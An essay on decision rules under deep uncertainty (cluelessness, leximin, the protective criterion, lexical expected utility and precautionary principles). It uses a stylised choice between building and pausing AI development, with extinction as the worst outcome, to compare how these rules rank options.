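*Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni 2026) argues that people who want what is best for everyone, however distant, can't justify preferring any action to any other, because they understand too little about the consequences. *From Cluelessness to Clarity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies to an earlier version of this argument, using pausing AI as its example. The post proposes asking which option has the less severe worst case. It rejects counting bad scenarios because anyone can split one scenario into several by describing it differently.

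The author illustrates this with an illness. Taking medicine could lead to a long, painful and expensive stay in hospital, and refusing it could lead to death. Someone who counted bad scenarios might refuse the medicine, since refusing has only one. State-counting leximin avoids this mistake because it counts only outcomes that are equally bad, and death is worse than anything the medicine leads to. But the objection about splitting applies to leximin when the worst cases tie.

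The author treats the worst cases of pausing and not pausing AI development as equally severe. Without a pause, companies might deploy a misaligned system before anyone notices the problem. With a pause, reckless developers might do the same, and responsible developers might release everything they had held back as soon as it ended. The author tries to break the tie by looking for each option's "floor", the point beyond which no available measure can improve the worst case. A government that builds could test systems and release them in stages, and one that pauses could use the time to negotiate agreements. The author leaves open which floor is higher.

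Most such measures would help in some states but not others. Suppose monitoring would catch misalignment caused by an employee's tampering but not by bad training. Monitored building then leads to survival in one half of s1 and extinction in the other, so its worst case is still extinction. A rule that compares only severity ranks it equal to Build, although it is better in one state and no worse in any. The rule therefore gives no reason to do the work the author recommends.

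Outcome-set leximin also does not depend on the number of states, and it can break ties between options with equal worst cases. However, it can rank a dominated option above the option that dominates it, which is worse than ranking the two equally.

### Rankings that survive every split

A more cautious approach keeps state-counting leximin but accepts its ranking of two options only if no split would change it. As explained earlier, the protective criterion gives exactly these rankings. Barberà and Jackson (1988), in *Maximin, leximin, and the protective criterion*, gave a set of axioms for it. Fiestras-Janeiro, Borm and van Megen (1996), in *Protective Behavior in Games*, define it by listing an option's distinct outcomes from worst to best, $a^1, a^2, \dots$, together with the set of states $S^1, S^2, \dots$ in which each occurs. Option $x$ dominates $y$ "in a protective way" if the outcomes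 and the sets match up to some place in the lists, and at the next place, $l$,

$$a^l(x) > a^l(y) \quad\text{or}\quad a^l(x) = a^l(y) \text{ and } S^l(x) \subsetneq S^l(y).$$

Here $\subsetneq$ means "is a proper subset of". In other words, at the lowest level that the two options reach in different states, the states in which $x$ reaches it are a proper subset of those in which $y$ does. (The subset is empty if $x$ never reaches that level.)

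The criterion doesn't rank Build and Pause, because each leads to catastrophe in a state where the other doesn't. It still wouldn't rank them if Pause led to a golden age in both other states, or if Build's other outcomes were barely better than extinction.

But the criterion does rank some policies. The verified pause described earlier, in which inspectors can stop a secretive company but not a foreign government, leads to extinction in only one half of s2, while the plain pause leads to extinction in both. The verified pause therefore ranks higher on every partition, even though its inspections make life slightly worse in s3. A government that used the criterion could rule out the plain pause but would still need another way to choose between building and the verified pause.

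### Deciding by lottery

Splitting a state also doesn't affect which option leximin ranks first if the government is willing to randomise. Fiestras-Janeiro and colleagues consider someone who can choose any lottery over the available options and values it in each state by its expected value there. They prove that the best lotteries under state-counting leximin, which they call the prudent criterion, are the same as the best lotteries under the protective criterion. Since splitting never affects the protective criterion, it can't affect which lotteries leximin ranks first.

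Suppose the government builds with probability $p$ and pauses otherwise. The expected values are

$$s1:\ 5(1-p), \qquad s2:\ 4p, \qquad s3:\ 5 + 4p.$$

The lowest of these is highest at $p = 5/9$, where the first two are both about 2.2. Build and Pause each have a worst case of 0, so the lottery ranks above both. Splitting s2 only repeats the 2.2, so the ranking stays the same. The proof relies on the same effect. If two options reach their lowest level in different states, each does better where the other does worst, so mixing them raises both states above that level.

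However, the government now needs numbers that measure how good the outcomes are, not just their order. Strangely, it can also become more likely to build because building has become less attractive. If a standoff were worth 1 instead of 4, for example, the best lottery would give building a probability of 5/6. Once the lottery is over, the government must either build or pause, and can face extinction either way. If each possible result of the draw counts as part of the state, the worst outcome is 0 again and the lottery's advantage disappears.

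### Unranked or equally good

Gustafsson notes that the protective criterion violates transitivity. One can see why by adding a slightly better version of Pause.

| | s1 | s2 | s3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| Pause | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Improved pause | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The criterion ranks Build neither above nor below either pause. This cannot mean that Build is exactly as good as each of them, because the two pauses would then be equally good by transitivity. The improved pause is better than the other in two states and the same in the third, and the criterion ranks it higher.

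In *Rational Behavior under Complete Ignorance*, Jaffray and Cohen (1980) required that changes to the list of states leave choices unchanged. They found that the possible criteria all involve intransitive indifference and are incompatible with assigning personal probabilities to events.

Strict rankings under the protective criterion are still transitive. If $x$ ranks above $y$ and $y$ above $z$, each comparison is settled at some level. At every level below the lower of these two, all three options have the same set of states. At the lower level itself, the set for $x$ is contained in the set for $y$, which is contained in the set for $z$. At least one inclusion is proper, so $x$ ranks above $z$.

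Congar and Maniquet (2010), in *A trichotomy of attitudes for decision-making under complete ignorance*, proved that only three criteria satisfy this weaker form of transitivity, duplication invariance, a strong version of dominance and two further conditions. The first is the protective criterion. The second is its mirror image, the "hazardous" criterion, which starts from the best outcomes and would rank Build first because only Build can lead to a 9. The third combines the other two. Anyone who accepts these conditions and wants to give priority to avoiding catastrophe therefore has to use the protective criterion.

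It seems better to read its lack of a ranking as incomparability. Build can be incomparable with each of two pauses even if one pause is better than the other, so the contradiction disappears. In the table, improving Pause a little also doesn't make it better than Build, which is the usual sign of incomparability. Gustafsson objects that two options can't rationally be incomparable if they differ only by a swap between states. This objection doesn't apply to Build and Pause, which differ in other ways too, but it does apply to the simplest cases, such as a choice between extinction in one state and extinction in another with everything else equal.

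Incomparability can still lead a government to make things worse for itself. Suppose it has negotiated the improved pause. It switches to Build, which is not ranked below the improved pause, and later to the plain Pause, which is not ranked below Build. It now has a worse pause than the one it gave up. This is a version of the money pump, a standard argument that rational preferences must rank every pair of options. DiGiovanni replies that the argument assumes decision-tree separability, roughly the principle that past choices don't affect what it is rational to do now. A government that rejects this principle can refuse the second switch because it has already made the first. That seems reasonable for a single administration, though a newly elected one may not feel bound by what its predecessor turned down.

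### DiGiovanni's case for having no ranking

DiGiovanni reaches a similar position by another route, in three steps:

- To justify preferring one action to another on impartial grounds, people need a reason to expect that they would assign it a higher expected value if they could take every consequence into account.
- If they understand the consequences too coarsely, they have no such reason.
- They do understand the consequences of any two actions too coarsely, partly because some possibilities have never occurred to anyone.

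DiGiovanni requires the better option to have the higher expected value on every plausible way of making vague probabilities and values precise. This is less strict than requiring it to do better in every scenario, which is how the reply on the Effective Altruism Forum describes his view. If every plausible set of probabilities made s1 much more likely than s2, Pause might pass DiGiovanni's test even though Build does better in s2. But DiGiovanni claims that we can't narrow down the probabilities and values that far.

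One objection is that the argument proves too much, since people never have a complete model of the consequences of even everyday decisions. DiGiovanni answers that their understanding is too coarse only when a comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. This closely resembles the reason for distrusting a leximin ranking that a split could reverse. But DiGiovanni considers only plausible weights on the states, while the protective criterion allows any weights, so his test could in principle rank options that the criterion leaves unranked.

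His worry about unknown possibilities also extends beyond splitting, because a ranking that holds under every split of the listed states may change when a new state is discovered. Suppose analysts realise that inspectors might leak a design that lets somebody else build a lethal AI. In this new state, the verified pause leads to extinction and the plain Pause doesn't. Each pause now has a catastrophic state that the other lacks, so the protective criterion no longer ranks the verified pause higher.

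DiGiovanni thinks a government can't assume that the unknown possibilities cancel out, because discovering a new possibility should change what we believe about those we haven't discovered, and those changes may not balance. He also denies that having to choose creates an impartial reason to choose one option over the other. Other values, such as honesty and compassion, can still guide people. A government could likewise appeal to its duties to its own citizens, but it would have to say what those duties imply about Build and Pause.

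### Weighting states by probability

Schwarz gives an example in which ignoring likelihood looks foolish. Two people in a park find a discarded plastic bag. One offers the other a million pounds, unless the bag contains a red tetrahedron marked "R.H.S." in green ink, in which case the other has to pay a penny. Almost anyone would accept, because the tetrahedron is so unlikely. Maximin rejects the offer because losing a penny is the worst possible outcome, and the protective criterion and both versions of leximin reject it too.

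Leximin can take likelihood into account by adding up the probabilities of states instead of counting them. Let $P(x,a)$ be the total probability of the states in which $x$ leads to level $a$. Then $x$ ranks above $y$ exactly when there is a level $a$ with

$$P(x,b) = P(y,b) \text{ for all } b < a \quad\text{and}\quad P(x,a) < P(y,a).$$

Suppose s1 has a probability of 10%, s2 of 4% and s3 of 86%. Build then carries a 10% risk of extinction and Pause a 4% risk, so Pause ranks higher. If the government splits s2 into a foreign rival at 3% and a secretive company at 1%, Pause's total risk is still 4%, and it would stay the same however many parts the government split s2 into.

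A government that can't give exact probabilities could give ranges and accept a ranking only if it holds for every combination of probabilities it considers possible.

| Probability of s1 | Probability of s2 | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | Pause |
| 10% to 20% | 1% to 4% | Pause |
| 2% to 30% | 1% to 20%, whatever s1 is | Neither |
| 2% to 30% | Always half that of s1 | Pause |

Overlapping ranges prevent a ranking only if s2 could be more probable than s1. The ranges on the last line overlap, but s1 is always more probable than s2. If the government allowed every assignment that gives each state a positive probability, its rankings would again be those of the protective criterion, because changing the probabilities can shift weight between states as freely as splitting the states can.

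Bartha and DesRoches (2021) and Steel and Bartha (2023) propose a related rule, lexical expected utility, as a model of the precautionary principle. Stefánsson explains the rule in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*. It minimises the probability of catastrophe and compares expected ordinary costs and benefits only if the options tie on that probability, much like Chipman's policy for an investor who fears bankruptcy.

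With the probabilities above, lexical expected utility also favours Pause. It differs from leximin when both options carry the same risk of extinction. Suppose s1 and s2 each have a probability of 4% and s3 has a probability of 92%. Leximin favours Pause because only Build can lead to the next-worst outcome, the standoff. Lexical expected utility instead compares averages. Leaving out extinction, Build scores 0.04 · 4 + 0.92 · 9 = 8.44 and Pause scores 0.04 · 5 + 0.92 · 5 = 4.8, so this rule favours Build.

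Stefánsson argues that in any such model, either the smallest possible difference in value has extreme consequences, or preferences can run in a circle, or no option is permissible. The first problem arises, for example, if a government counts $x$ patients in intensive care as a catastrophe. Its experts agree that at most $x - 1$ patients will need intensive care, so it is about to decide against a lockdown. Then another expert, the least reliable, predicts $x$. Because this expert might be right, no economic benefit can now justify staying open. Making the threshold vague avoids this problem but leads to one of the other two.

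This version of the trilemma may not apply to extinction. Stefánsson grants that extinction may differ in kind from near-extinction, although he notes that one could see extinction as a matter of how many people ever live. But he finds it very hard to believe that no benefit could outweigh any chance of a catastrophe, and the probability-weighted version of leximin has that implication. If Build carried a 4.01% risk of extinction and Pause a 4% risk, it would rank Pause above Build however good Build's other outcomes were.

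Expected value would allow a trade-off. With the original 10% and 4%, and the table's numbers taken as real measures of value, Build's expected value is 3.1 higher than Pause's before counting extinction. Pause has 6 percentage points less extinction risk, so it ranks higher only if extinction is worse than about −52 on this scale. The lexical rules are appealing because they avoid the hard task of deciding how bad extinction is compared with a standoff. Stefánsson accepts that these rules might sometimes lead to better decisions in practice, when working out exact probabilities and utilities would be futile.

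### Ranking likelihoods without numbers

The government might not need numerical probabilities. If it judges that s1 is more likely than s2, then extinction is more likely under Build than under Pause, so Pause ranks higher. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, thinks such judgments can be justified even when the science is very uncertain. For example, a planner might have good evidence that reflecting sunlight away from the Earth would make a climate catastrophe less likely, without knowing by how much.

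However, the ranking has to cover combinations of states. A government may know that s1 is more likely than a foreign rival, and more likely than a secretive company, without knowing whether it is more likely than the two combined. If s1 has a probability of 10%, it is more likely than the two combined when each has a probability of 4%, but less likely when each has a probability of 6%. A government that ranked only the states on its list could again change the result by splitting them.

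David Kelsey's rule, which compares options first in the most likely state, also depends on how states are divided. If s1, s2 and s3 have probabilities of 10%, 4% and 86%, s3 is the most likely state, so Build wins. If s3 is split into ten states of 8.6% each, s1 becomes the most likely, so Pause wins.

Another difficulty is deciding how much more likely a catastrophe must be under one option for that to settle the choice. Martin Peterson's precautionary principle, which Stefánsson analyses, applies only if one option is "sufficiently" more likely to be fatal and the risk isn't negligible. This prevents tiny differences in risk from settling every choice, but it can make the ranking circular. Four policies might have extinction risks of 4%, 6%, 8% and 10%, each bringing larger benefits than the one before. If a difference of two percentage points is too small to count but six is enough, the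 benefits may make each policy better than the last, even though the first is better than the fourth. Stefánsson proves that the principle conflicts with transitivity under fairly weak assumptions about such trade-offs. Ignoring risks below some threshold avoids the circle, but planners may then have to evaluate together every policy they will ever consider, since risks that are acceptable separately can add up.

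Alcalde-Unzu, Arlegi and Ballester (2012), in *Uncertainty with ordinal likelihood information*, do without states, partly because people can divide them arbitrarily. They describe an option by its possible outcomes, listed from most to least likely. With the probabilities above, Build becomes (9, 0, 4) and Pause becomes (5, 0). Their model doesn't compare likelihoods between options, so it can't represent the judgment that extinction is more likely under Build. Someone could infer this from Build's list, but only by using the original table, which shows that Build leads to extinction in s1 and to the standoff in s2.

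The model has an impossibility result of its own. Alcalde-Unzu and colleagues consider three properties:

- **Reordering.** An option improves if a better outcome swaps places with a worse one that was more likely.
- **Dominance.** Adding a least likely outcome that is better than all the others improves an option, and adding one that is worse than all the others makes it worse.
- **Composition.** If one list is better than another, and a third is better than a fourth, then the first followed by the third is at least as good as the second followed by the fourth.

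Dominance, composition and reordering conflict even with only three outcomes. Dominance implies that (0, 5) is better than (0), and that (9) is better than (9, 5). Composition then implies that (0, 5, 9) is at least as good as (0, 9, 5). But reordering implies that (0, 9, 5) is better, because the 9 has moved ahead of the 5.

Alcalde-Unzu and colleagues drop composition because they think the effect of adding an outcome should depend on how many outcomes an option already has. They therefore start with rules, including versions of leximin, that compare only options with the same number of outcomes, and then extend them to options with different numbers. Build has three outcomes and Pause has two, but Pause would also have three if the government counted extinction from a foreign government's AI and extinction from a secretive company's AI as different outcomes.
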